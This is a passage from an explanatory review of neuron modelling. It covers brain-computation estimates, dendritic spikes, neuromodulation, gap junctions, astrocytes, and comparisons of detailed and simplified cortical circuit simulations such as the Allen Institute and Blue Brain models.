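The size of a surrogate also affects estimates of how much computing a whole brain does. These are usually given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The best-known estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to forecast when AI systems could do what people do. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimating, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

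The simplest estimate of the brain's computing rate treats neurons as point neurons and counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each has 1,000 synapses and each synapse receives one spike a second, the total is about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten times as many synapses or spikes would bring it to 10¹⁵.

Surrogates lead to much larger numbers. If each parameter takes part in about one operation per millisecond, the branched ELM neuron needs about 8,000 operations per millisecond, or 8 million a second. The same reasoning applies to the other surrogates:

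| Model of one neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | For 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per synaptic event | 1,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Branched ELM neuron | 8 million | about 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| ELM neuron | 53 million | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Convolutional network | 10 billion | about 10²¹ |

The estimate for the branched ELM neuron is about 700 times Carlsmith's figure, and the one for the convolutional network is about a million times as large as his. The surrogate-based estimate fell more than a thousandfold between 2021 and 2023, although the simulated neuron was the same and the drop did not come from new knowledge about the brain. Each estimate is therefore a poor measure of what a neuron computes. It gives an amount of computing that is enough to imitate the target with one method, and a better method may need less.

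The branched ELM neuron imitates a whole dendritic tree with about as much computation as seven Hodgkin–Huxley point neurons, based on Izhikevich's disputed operation count for the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

Applying the figure to every neuron also exaggerates the total. Hay and colleagues modelled a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, which is among the largest and most elaborate cells in the cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion or so neurons, at 8 million operations a second each, gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and many of those neurons are simpler than the modelled cell.

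Carlsmith's estimate and the surrogate estimates also measure different things. A surrogate has to reproduce one cell's spikes to the millisecond, whereas Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks, which a system could do without copying any neuron. If the brain's performance depends only loosely on exact spike times, the computing needed to reproduce those times is a poor guide to the computing needed to match that performance. But if much of the useful computation happens in the dendrites, one operation per synaptic event is too few. Injection tests and surrogate tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because they measure how well a model predicts a neuron's output, not what the rest of the brain does with it.

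Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammalian brain neuron by neuron are now memory and the speed at which processors exchange data, so arithmetic may not be the main obstacle. Storing separate parameters for 86 billion branched ELM neurons, at four bytes per parameter, would take about 2.8 million gigabytes.

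## Experiments on what simple models omit

Experiments on living tissue can contradict a modeller's assumptions about a neuron's dendrites. Researchers record a mechanism that point neurons lack, then block or trigger it and see what changes. The results often contradict one particular assumption, and the modeller may be able to correct it by adding a variable, a slower timescale, or a gain (a multiplier on a neuron's response) that depends on the animal's state.

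### Dendritic spikes in human cortex

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) studied slices of cortex surgically removed from epilepsy and tumour patients. They placed one electrode on a pyramidal neuron's cell body and another on its apical dendrite, the long branch that rises towards the brain's surface. A steady voltage in the dendrite fell to 37% of its size over 195 µm. A signal that started 400 µm from the cell body would therefore arrive at about 13% of its original strength, and many synapses are farther away.

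The dendrites also produced spikes of their own. A drug that blocks sodium channels did not stop these spikes, but cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, did. Unlike ordinary spikes, these were tallest when the injected current only just reached threshold, and they shrank as the current grew. If x is the current divided by the threshold current, the average decline follows

height = e^(−(x − 1)/0.39)

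as a fraction of the maximum. A current 40% above threshold gives a spike 36% as tall, and a current of twice the threshold gives one only 8% as tall.

Exclusive-or (XOR) outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is active. A unit that adds its inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂, and applies a threshold θ cannot compute XOR. Each input must be enough to make the unit fire by itself, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, and θ must be above zero or the unit would fire without any input. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active. The same argument applies to any model neuron whose output can only rise with its total input, including the LIF neuron under steady current. It does not apply to the human dendrites, because their response falls as input rises past the threshold. If each of two inputs supplies exactly the threshold current, either one alone evokes a full spike,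 and the two together evoke almost nothing.

Gidon and colleagues demonstrated XOR in a compartmental model, not in a recorded neuron. The model had two groups of 25 synapses on the same stretch of dendrite. Either group alone triggered a tall dendritic spike, and both together triggered a small one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the tall spike, because inhibition lowered the voltage to the range where the spikes are tallest.

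The recordings only partly support this. Dendritic spikes triggered firing at the cell body in 17 of 37 cells and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20. Of 12 cells whose dendrites spiked repeatedly and drove the cell body, four fired less as the dendritic current increased. One of these fired at 260 and 275 picoamperes (pA) but not at smaller or larger currents. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) accept only that such a dendrite could compute XOR "in principle". They also note that human samples differ in disease, brain region, drug history and patient age, which makes studies hard to compare.

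*High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) describes dendritic sodium spikes in human and rat cells that, unlike the narrowly tuned calcium spikes, occurred over a wide range of inputs. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*, found that NMDA spikes were harder to evoke in human dendrites than in rodent ones, and attributed this to the greater width of human dendrites. These findings need not conflict, since one dendrite can contain several kinds of channel, but they make it risky to treat the calcium spikes as the normal way human neurons combine their inputs.

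Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated the effect under more natural input. When synapses fired at random times, 18 to 20 of every 20 simulations produced the XOR pattern. The combined input held the dendrite at a high voltage, where new calcium spikes were small. This sustained voltage spread to the cell body and stopped it from firing. When all the synapses fired at the same instant, the voltage fell back too soon and the pattern disappeared. The simulations used Gidon and colleagues' equation for the calcium current, so they are not independent evidence for the narrow tuning. Li and colleagues say that the full effect still needs testing in living neurons.

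A point neuron can compute XOR if its response curve rises and then falls. However, one curve is not enough to describe the cells that fired less with more dendritic current, because they fired more with more current at the cell body. A modest change to the simple model, adding a second compartment, can supply both curves. *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes a two-compartment model designed for computer chips that imitate neurons, with Hodgkin–Huxley currents in one compartment and the calcium current in the other.

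The human recordings are therefore evidence against the point neuron, but not against all small models. They also don't show that the cortex needs dendrites to compute XOR, because a small network of point neurons can compute it too.

### Dendrites in living animals

Neurons in a slice have lost most of their natural input. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, recorded from layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons in living mice, in the area of cortex that processes whisker touch. They gave the cells a fluorescent protein whose brightness changes with voltage, so they could film several branches of one neuron at once, and a second protein that let them excite the cells with light.

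In anaesthetised and quietly awake mice, the voltage rose and fell largely together across the apical dendrites. Voltages in branches more than 300 µm apart had a correlation of 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in the awake state. Measurement noise would have limited the correlation to about 0.94 and 0.85, respectively, even if the voltages had been identical. In awake mice, isolated events in single branches occurred about three times a minute, while spikes spread back from the cell body 77 times a minute. None of the isolated events triggered a spike at the cell body. If these results hold more widely, a point neuron may predict a cell's firing better than experiments on brain slices suggest.

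The branches may still be able to act separately. When Wong-Campos and colleagues shone light on a single branch, most of the response stayed there. They concluded that the branches behaved alike mainly because they were receiving similar input. The input might be less similar in a mouse performing a difficult task. Their light stimuli were also weaker than the currents other experimenters have used to evoke local dendritic events.

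The first spike in a burst that travelled back from the cell body reached the far dendritic branches at about half the height of later ones. Spikes returning 50 to 100 ms after the start of a burst were about 13% taller than the height at which they later settled. A model that only predicts when the cell fires can omit these changes in height, but a model of learning may need them, because the returning spikes help determine which synapses change. An extra variable that tracks recent firing might be enough, without a model of the whole dendritic tree.

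#### Blocking and triggering dendritic spikes

Layer 5 pyramidal neurons can produce long calcium events in their apical dendrites, called plateau potentials, which make the cell body fire in bursts. *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016) linked this activity to touch in mice trained to report faint whisker movements. Calcium signals in the dendrites correlated with the mice's detection threshold, and manipulating the dendrites shifted it. According to *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception*, inhibiting the dendrites with a drug made detection less likely, and activating them made it more likely. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* reports that when researchers activated the dendrites with light, mice sometimes licked as if a whisker had moved when none had.

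In *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020) compared two classes of layer 5 neuron. Detection depended almost exclusively on the dendrites of cells that send their output below the cortex, so a model that treats all layer 5 cells as one population would miss this difference.

The manipulations show that dendritic activity influences detection, but they do not establish that detection requires dendritic spikes. Changing the dendrites also changes how much the cells fire, and raising their firing in another way might shift the detection threshold as much. A stricter test would block the dendritic spikes while restoring the cells' usual output by other means. If detection recovered, the dendrites would matter only through the firing they cause, and a simpler neuron with the right firing rate could replace the detailed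 one.

Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, simulated the whisker experiments with a much simplified neuron. Its cell body is an Izhikevich neuron, and its apical dendrite is a second compartment that can switch into a plateau. During a plateau, the cell body's reset values change so that it fires in bursts. Input from the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex, determines how likely the two compartments are to affect each other.

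Inhibiting either the dendrites or part of the thalamus made weak touches harder for the mice to detect, and a network of these neurons reproduced the direction of both shifts. In the model, inhibiting the dendrites made plateaus harder to start, whereas inhibiting the thalamus mainly disconnected the dendrite from the cell body. A single adjustable gain could reproduce either shift in behaviour, but not the difference between their causes.

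Plateaus also change what inhibition does. In most point-neuron models, an inhibitory input lowers the voltage by an amount that depends on its strength. In slices of mouse hippocampus, however, Vaasjo, Kotermanski and colleagues (2026) found that inhibiting the dendrites either ended a plateau completely or left it running (*Dendritic Inhibition Terminates Plateau Potentials in CA1 Pyramidal Neurons*). The plateau became easier to end the longer it lasted, and blocking one type of calcium-activated potassium channel made plateaus last longer. A modeller might capture these results with an on/off state for the plateau and a variable that slowly makes it less stable.

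#### Teaching signals

Dendrites may also carry signals that cannot be detected from a cell's output. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues chose eight to ten layer 5 neurons and rewarded mice for making one group of them more active and the other less active. The experimenters therefore knew how each neuron's activity should change. The team's university, MIT, reported in March 2026 that the mice learned the task within a week, and that the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites during learning. When the team inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn.

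A model neuron with only one number for its activity cannot also hold a separate instruction to become more or less active. The simplest fix is to give each unit a second number. Artificial neural networks do this during training, when backpropagation, the usual training method, calculates how each unit's activity affected the error. The mouse result does not show that the cortex uses backpropagation. Inhibiting the dendrites might also have disrupted the changes in synapses directly, instead of removing an instruction.

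### One circuit, several rhythms

Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses behave, which contradicts the assumption that a circuit's connections and its cells' properties stay fixed. Much of the evidence comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. The ganglion keeps producing rhythms in a dish, including the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of neurons fire in a fixed order that repeats about once a second.

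In 2001 Andrew Swensen and Eve Marder studied six substances that alter this rhythm in crabs. All six switch on the same inward current, but in different sets of neurons. Two of them, the peptides proctolin and CCAP, produced measurably different rhythms. Proctolin switches on the current in some neurons where CCAP doesn't, so Swensen and Marder applied CCAP and used a dynamic clamp to add the current to some of those neurons. In a dynamic clamp, a computer reads a neuron's voltage many times a second and injects the current that open channels would carry. With the added current, the rhythm closely resembled the one proctolin produces.

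For these two peptides, a simple model therefore needs only one extra current, switched on in the right cells. Adjusting a single gain for the whole network would fail, because all six substances activate the same current and the rhythm depends on which cells have it. Other modulators require different changes to the model. In 1990 Patsy Dickinson, Marder and a colleague showed in lobsters that a peptide could fuse two separate rhythms into one by strengthening synapses between the circuits.

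The number of possible corrections to a simple model grows quickly in larger brains. In *A connectome is not enough*, a 2021 commentary on the fruit fly brain, Scheffer and Meinertzhagen counted hundreds of known or suspected neuromodulators. The effects of two modulators may not simply add, so tens of thousands of combinations might matter. Some modulators also spread beyond the synapse that releases them. Dopamine in one part of the fly's brain acts over a radius of about 2 µm. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that a static image of tissue cannot show which modulators were active at that moment. They propose training models to predict how a neuron's parameters change from one chemical state to another, instead of assigning each neuron one fixed set.

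Experimenters usually bathe the whole ganglion in one substance, while a living crab releases mixtures in particular places and amounts. The experiments show which rhythms a fixed circuit can produce, but recordings from intact animals are needed to learn which of those rhythms occur naturally, and when.

### Signals that bypass the chemical synapses

At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, protein channels connect two neurons directly. Current flows between them in proportion to the difference in their voltages, even if neither is spiking:

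I = g_c(V₁ − V₂)

If a steady current raises the voltage of one passive neuron by 10 mV, the voltage of a neighbouring cell rises by g_c/(g + g_c) of that amount, where g is the neighbour's leak conductance. If g_c is a tenth of g, the neighbour's voltage rises by about 0.9 mV.

The LIF neuron can include gap-junction current as one more term in its voltage equation. A real spike also sends a pulse of current through the junction, but LIF spikes have no shape, so the modeller has to add that pulse separately. Gap junctions are harder to include in a rate model, because a neuron can pass current through them even when it is not firing.

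Electrical synapses can also hide differences between cells. In the pyloric circuit, they keep a pacemaker neuron called AB in step with two neurons called PD, so modellers often combine the three into one unit. In 1984 Marder and Judith Eisen isolated the two types by filling selected cells with a dye and killing those cells with light. Dopamine excited the isolated AB neuron but inhibited the isolated PD neurons. Combining the neurons is a reasonable simplification without dopamine, but a model with dopamine present needs at least two units.

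The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that maps of the fly's wiring do not include electrical synapses, and quotes Marder's warning that models built from these maps will miss "a lot of parallel pathways". Scheffer and Meinertzhagen write that gap junctions, which form electrical synapses, are hard to see in tissue prepared the usual way for electron microscopy. They also knew of no way to block or activate gap junctions only in selected cells, which limits experiments on their function.

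#### The worm's signal-propagation atlas

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its wiring, including many of its gap junctions, since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues published a test of how well that map predicts signal flow. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in the worm's head and recorded calcium signals in the others, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons.

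The signals measured between the worms' neurons differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also signal outside synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to cells with matching receptors. Experiments on mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides confirmed this. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, including between neurons with no direct connection. Modellers had often treated neuropeptides as a slow background influence, but adding only a slow influence to a model would not reproduce these fast signals.

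Replacing the connection strengths is more promising. The measured atlas describes each pair of neurons only by the response that one evokes in the other, but it predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. A network of simple units might therefore work if its weights came from measured signals, not just synapse counts.

An entry in the atlas does not prove a direct link between two neurons, because the signal may have passed through several others before reaching the second. Calcium is also an indirect and fairly slow measure of voltage. The worms were awake but unable to move, and neuromodulators may change the strength of signals when a worm crawls or feeds.

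### Astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped glia (non-neuronal brain cells) that surround synapses. Most neuron models leave them out because modelers assume they only support neurons. Three studies published together in 2025 tested this assumption for norepinephrine, a neuromodulator that the brain releases during arousal and surprise.

Katheryn Lefton, Thomas Papouin and colleagues found that norepinephrine weakens synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus by acting on receptors on astrocytes, rather than on neurons as neuroscientists had generally assumed. When they deleted these receptors from astrocytes, the synapses stopped responding to norepinephrine. Astrocytes responded to it by releasing ATP, which turned into adenosine, and adenosine reduced the amount of transmitter that neurons released.

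Alex Chen, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found a similar pathway in young zebrafish. Fish whose swimming doesn't move them forward eventually stop swimming for a while. Norepinephrine triggers this pause through astrocyte-like cells, and the resulting adenosine suppresses swimming.

A point-neuron model can reproduce the weakening without containing an astrocyte. Let N be the level of norepinephrine and let a variable A follow it slowly:

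τ dA/dt = −A + N

Each synaptic strength w then becomes w/(1 + kA), where k is a constant. A is a state-dependent gain with its own timescale, and it would take the same form if the receptors were on neurons. The deletion experiment identifies the cell type responsible, which matters for predicting the effect of a drug that acts on astrocytes, but it does not show that the network needs that cell type for any particular computation.

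In the third study, by Kevin Guttenplan, Marc Freeman and colleagues, a signal related to norepinephrine determined whether astrocytes in fruit flies responded to other neurotransmitters at all. The same gating occurred in mammalian astrocytes. A model of this effect would need a more complicated gain that depends on two chemicals together.

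## Simulating the same circuit with more and less detail

In a simulation, a researcher can remove one detail from a circuit, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the activity of the two versions. Blocking a mechanism in living tissue usually disturbs other things too. But nobody has measured most of a circuit's parameters, so the modeller has to choose them. A difference between the versions might disappear if the modeller tuned the simpler one better, and an agreement might come from the tuning alone.

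### Degeneracy in a three-cell circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how freely a modeller can choose parameters. They used three model cells to simulate the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in the lobster's stomach. One cell represented the AB and PD pacemaker neurons, another the LP neuron, and the third the PY neurons. Each was a point neuron with eight kinds of membrane current, and seven inhibitory synapses linked them.

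Instead of searching for the best parameter values, the researchers simulated every combination on a grid. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their amounts of each ion channel. Four of the synapses could take five strengths and the three synapses onto PY could take six, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage nearly fixed. The number of circuits was

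5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

In a living lobster, the pacemaker fires first, then LP, then PY. About four million of the model circuits (20%) produced bursts in that order. A stricter test compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length and the delays between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all the model circuits.

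The successful circuits had little in common. Each of the 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm with some set of synapses, and six of the seven synapses took every strength on the grid. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY. Half of its possible strengths were above 3 nanosiemens, but only 0.1% of the successful circuits used one of them. This synapse is also weak in the animal. Even among the 633 circuits that Prinz and colleagues found to match one chosen circuit to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses still covered the full range.

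This is an example of degeneracy, in which different parameter settings or mechanisms produce the same behaviour. The parameters still matter, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test, and circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced very different rhythms. The outcome depends on the combination of parameters. The pacemaker inhibits both LP and PY, each through a fast synapse and a slow one, and each cell fires when its inhibition wears off. LP tends to fire before PY if most of LP's inhibition comes through the fast synapse and most of PY's through the slow one. Many different pairs of synaptic strengths meet this condition. In the circuits examined with the opposite arrangement, PY fired first.

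Degeneracy affects any test that removes a detail from a model. If a modeller deletes a current from one tuned circuit and the rhythm stops, another circuit with the same rhythm might have continued without it. It is safer to repeat the test on many circuits that behave alike. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* did this with 100 versions of the three-cell model, and the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own currents.

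Such a simulation can show which parameter values would work, but not which ones lobsters have. *Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether a database of model circuits can adequately show how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues had some evidence from animals, because measurements of single currents in the same identified neuron differ severalfold between individuals. They also pointed out that the real circuit has to keep working under many neuromodulators, which might rule out some of the solutions they found.

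Even when the neurons are simplified, circuits with very different parameters can fire in the same order. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of pyloric circuits built from much simpler units, similar to rate units. The circuits all fired in the same order, but seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

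### Replacing the detailed neurons of layer 4

Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018), in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, compared detailed and simple neurons in a much larger circuit. They modelled 45,000 neurons in layer 4 of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus. The central 10,000 were biophysically detailed, with between 91 and 264 compartments each. The 35,000 surrounding neurons were LIF neurons, included so that the detailed cells would not sit at an artificial edge. The thalamus was represented by 9,000 filters that turned any film into spikes.

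The researchers tuned the synapses by hand, using only half a second of a grey screen and half a second of a drifting grating (a pattern of moving stripes). They then ran the model without further changes on natural images, films, flashes and other gratings. It reproduced many features of the recordings, including how strongly excitatory cells prefer one orientation.

For the comparison, they replaced every detailed neuron with an LIF neuron, keeping the same connections and inputs, and retuned the synapses by the same procedure. They built two such versions. In one, each synapse delivered its whole effect in an instant. In the other, the synaptic current rose or decayed over time. Most of the qualitative trends survived in both. Average firing rates were similar to the detailed model's, for example, and films still produced more selective responses than gratings. The quantities matched less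 well:

| | Detailed neurons | LIF, instantaneous synapses | LIF, synapses with a time course | Living mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rhythm of the population (cycles per second) | about 20 | largely absent | 10 to 20 | about 20 |
| Thalamus's share of the excitatory current | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The rhythm probably disappeared because the synapses were instantaneous, which left out how long inhibition lasts. In the usual account of such fast rhythms, excitatory cells drive inhibitory cells, which then silence the excitatory cells until the inhibition fades, so the length of a cycle depends on the duration of the inhibition. Giving the synapses a time course brought back a rhythm near the right speed, even though the neurons still had no dendrites.

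The thalamus's share of the excitatory current shows how much the layer amplifies its input, because the rest comes from the cortex. A share of 0.41 means that the total excitatory current is 1/0.41, or about 2.4 times, what the thalamus supplies. This ratio is 2.8 in mice, 1.9 in the LIF version with instantaneous synapses and 1.5 in the LIF version with more realistic synapses. The more realistic synapses improved the rhythm but moved the amplification further from its value in mice, so a modeller who checked only one of these outputs would draw a conclusion about synaptic timing that depended on which one they checked.

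Arkhipov and colleagues also changed the wiring. In their standard model, excitatory neurons that preferred similar orientations connected to each other more often and more strongly, a pattern called like-to-like. Assigning the connection strengths at random removed most of the cells' preference for particular orientations, while randomising only which neurons connected barely weakened it. The LIF versions gave the same result. For orientation preference, the rule for synaptic strength mattered far more than whether a neuron had one compartment or 264.

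The comparison did not test the effect of dendritic spikes, because the detailed neurons had voltage-dependent channels only at the cell body. Arkhipov and colleagues expect point neurons to be inadequate where dendritic spikes matter. They do not rule out that LIF networks could match the rhythm or the amplification, since better tuning might have removed the difference. If the difference is real, its cause is uncertain, because the versions differed in their dendrites, their synapses and the currents that make a cell adapt. The researchers suggest testing point neurons with Hodgkin–Huxley currents, which would separate the effect of the dendrites from that of the channels.

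### The same 230,000 neurons at two levels of detail

In 2020 Yazan Billeh, Arkhipov and colleagues extended the model to every layer of the mouse's primary visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons in 17 classes. They built a detailed version and a point-neuron version. According to *About the model*, from the Allen Institute, where they worked, every neuron has a counterpart in the other version with the same position and connections. In the detailed version, about 50,000 central neurons have dendrites, and LIF neurons surround them. The point-neuron version uses only generalised LIF neurons, which add currents that follow each spike. Because the neurons are matched, a difference between the versions cannot come from chance differences in wiring.

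*Brain Modeling ToolKit* (Dai, Gratiy and colleagues, 2020) reports that both versions had firing rates and direction selectivity similar to those recorded in mice, across layers and cell classes. To simulate one second of activity, the detailed version needed 384 processor cores for slightly over an hour, while the point version needed one core for about three minutes. The detailed version therefore used roughly 7,700 times as much processor time, even though fewer than a quarter of its neurons had dendrites. The two versions ran on different simulation programs, so the neuron models may not account for the whole difference.

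The point version's firing rates are accurate, but only the detailed version can produce an extracellular field potential, the voltage that an electrode picks up in the fluid between neurons. Current enters a neuron at its synapses and leaves through the membrane elsewhere, and this separation creates a voltage outside the cell. In a point neuron, the current enters and leaves at the same spot, so the effects on the outside voltage cancel. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* uses the detailed version to investigate the field potentials that a bright flash evokes in mice.

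### Removing the limits on synaptic strength

Hand-tuning limits all these comparisons, but researchers can now adjust millions of synapses automatically. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same cortical area with about 67,000 point neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. The wiring statistics came from electron microscope images of mouse cortex, and the range of synaptic strengths came from recordings of pairs of neurons.

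At each training step, the computer simulated the network and compared its activity with recordings from mice. It then calculated how a small change in each synapse would affect the mismatch, and adjusted all the synapses together. A spike is all-or-none and has no slope to follow, so the calculation used a smooth approximation instead. Training could not add or remove connections, and it kept each neuron's outgoing connections either all excitatory or all inhibitory, a modelling rule known as Dale's law. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor.

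Ito and colleagues trained the networks on half-second stretches of grey screen and drifting gratings, then showed them 118 natural images. Training raised the median score for similarity to the recorded firing rates from 0.24 to 0.65. The similarity score for how selectively neurons responded to particular images rose from 0.32 to 0.58. The networks also predicted that one class of layer 5 neuron would respond less reliably to repeated images than the other excitatory cells in that layer, and separate data from mice confirmed this. The training targets were the same for all these cells, so the difference probably came from their wiring.

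In the standard networks, training had to keep the strengths of the synapses between any two cell types close to the measured distribution. The researchers then trained ten new networks without this constraint. These matched the recordings slightly better, with a median score of 0.73 against 0.70 for peak firing rates and 0.68 against 0.64 for orientation selectivity.

The wiring rules differed, however. In the standard networks, excitatory neurons generally had stronger synapses onto cells with similar responses, while many inhibitory neurons had stronger synapses onto cells with opposite responses. In the networks without the limit, pairs with either strongly similar or strongly opposite responses acquired strong synapses. Among excitatory neurons in layer 2/3, the standard networks favoured pairs that preferred the same direction of motion, whereas the networks without the limit favoured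 pairs that preferred different orientations.

This is degeneracy on a larger scale than in the lobster circuit, and activity alone could not have revealed it. Training without limits on synaptic strength finds a different solution that fits equally well, so a modeller can drop the limits if the network only needs realistic firing rates, but not if the aim is to learn how the cortex is wired.

It is only partly known whether the standard networks have the same wiring rules as the brain. Ito and colleagues compared them with microscope images in which the size of a synapse indicates its strength. The like-to-like rule held for excitatory connections as a whole, and separately for those from layer 2/3 to layer 5 and those within layer 5. For most other pathways, too few synapses had been measured to test the prediction.

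### Blue Brain and its successors

The Blue Brain Project took the opposite approach and included as much biology as its builders could. Henry Markram launched it with IBM in Switzerland in 2005 to reconstruct a mouse brain in a computer. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, he assumed that modellers could start building a brain before they knew everything about it.

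The project's first large result, published in 2015, was a model of a piece of cortex from a two-week-old rat. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* gives its size as 31,346 neurons of 55 shapes. There were about eight million connections between them. Nobody had mapped those connections, so a program found the places where the model's axons and dendrites came close together, then selected among these possible contacts using measurements such as the number of synapses per connection.

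O'Reilly, Iavarone and colleagues (2017) defend their project's method in *A data-driven pipeline for digital reconstruction of somatosensory thalamic microcircuitry*. They argue that sparse data are enough to reconstruct a dense map of a circuit, and that the resulting model can predict new experimental findings. They reason that measurements constrain one another. For example, the shapes of the neurons and how densely they are packed limit which wiring patterns are physically possible.

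The project's later cortex model, which Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, has about 4.2 million neurons. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* simulates about 210,000 of them to explain the signal that a whisker flick produces in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity made from outside the brain. The neurons' firing after a simulated flick closely matches recordings from living animals, layer by layer. The study also runs a second version of the model with different connections, which lets researchers check whether an explanation depends on the estimated wiring.

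*Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a detailed model of the mouse motor cortex with over 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. The model predicts how firing changes when the mouse moves, when a drug blocks norepinephrine receptors, and when experimenters inactivate the thalamus. Predicting the effect of an intervention is a harder test than reproducing ordinary activity, because many circuits with the same ordinary activity would respond differently to the drug.

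In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission about the Human Brain Project, a larger European programme that Markram helped to lead. They objected that its approach was too narrow and might well miss its goals. Other critics object to the models themselves. O'Leary, Sutton and Marder complained that unmeasured quantities affect detailed models most, and a model of cortex with estimated wiring contains many such quantities. Degeneracy strengthens their complaint, because a model can match the recorded activity even if its estimates are wrong. Miłkowski objects that a model as complex as the brain is as hard to understand, which would apply even if every estimate were correct.

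Arkhipov and colleagues reply, in effect, that a detailed model is a consistent summary of what researchers know, and that its failures can be more instructive than its successes. Their layer 4 model had almost no direction selectivity, but cells in mice have a clear preference for one direction of motion. They attributed this to the simulated thalamic cells, which all responded briefly, whereas some real ones respond for as long as the stimulus lasts. The diagnosis is useful, but it probably did not require detailed neurons, because the LIF versions received the same simulated input.

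### The choice of outputs

Researchers usually cannot compare two versions of a large network spike by spike. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman built an early simulation of the whole human cortex from neurons with simplified dendrites, and *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* reports that it was extremely sensitive to how it started. In such a network, two runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions soon produce different spikes. Modellers therefore compare statistics such as average firing rates, and have to decide which ones matter.

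Some outputs are easy to match at any level of detail. Dai and colleagues simulated a network of 12,500 neurons with detailed cells, then with point neurons, and then as just three connected populations. They adjusted each version until it produced a rhythm of about 20 cycles a second. The agreement therefore shows only that all three levels can produce the rhythm, and is not evidence that the dendrites or the individual neurons make no difference.

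Judging a model by its performance on tasks can give a different result from judging it by its firing statistics. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, tested the central 51,978 neurons of Billeh and colleagues' point-neuron model on five visual tasks, such as detecting that an image had changed. They read the network's answers from small groups of layer 5 neurons, because many layer 5 cells send output to other brain areas. With its original synaptic strengths, the model performed near chance (42% on average across the tasks). After training, it averaged 94%.

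The readout method mattered almost as much as the training. When Chen and colleagues added an artificial output unit that received signals from every neuron, and trained only that unit's connections, the original network reached 87%. Its activity already contained most of the information needed for the tasks, but the layer 5 groups could not use it. A comparison of two neuron models on these tasks could therefore give different results depending on the readout.

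Comparing two versions of a circuit cannot reveal the effect of something both omit, whichever outputs are compared. In Arkhipov and colleagues' layer 4 model, for example, neither the detailed neurons nor the LIF neurons had synapses that weaken with repeated use. If such weakening helps to produce divisive normalisation in the cortex, the two versions could agree closely on how neurons respond to contrast and both be wrong.

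## Models built from complete wiring diagrams

The Blue Brain Project had to estimate which of its neurons connect to each other, but for a few small animals, researchers have mapped the connections by tracing neurons through electron microscope images. These maps, called connectomes, show which neurons connect and by how many synapses. A map of the fruit fly's central brain includes more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Models built from such maps keep every connection but simplify every neuron, so researchers can use them to test how much of a brain's function follows from its wiring.

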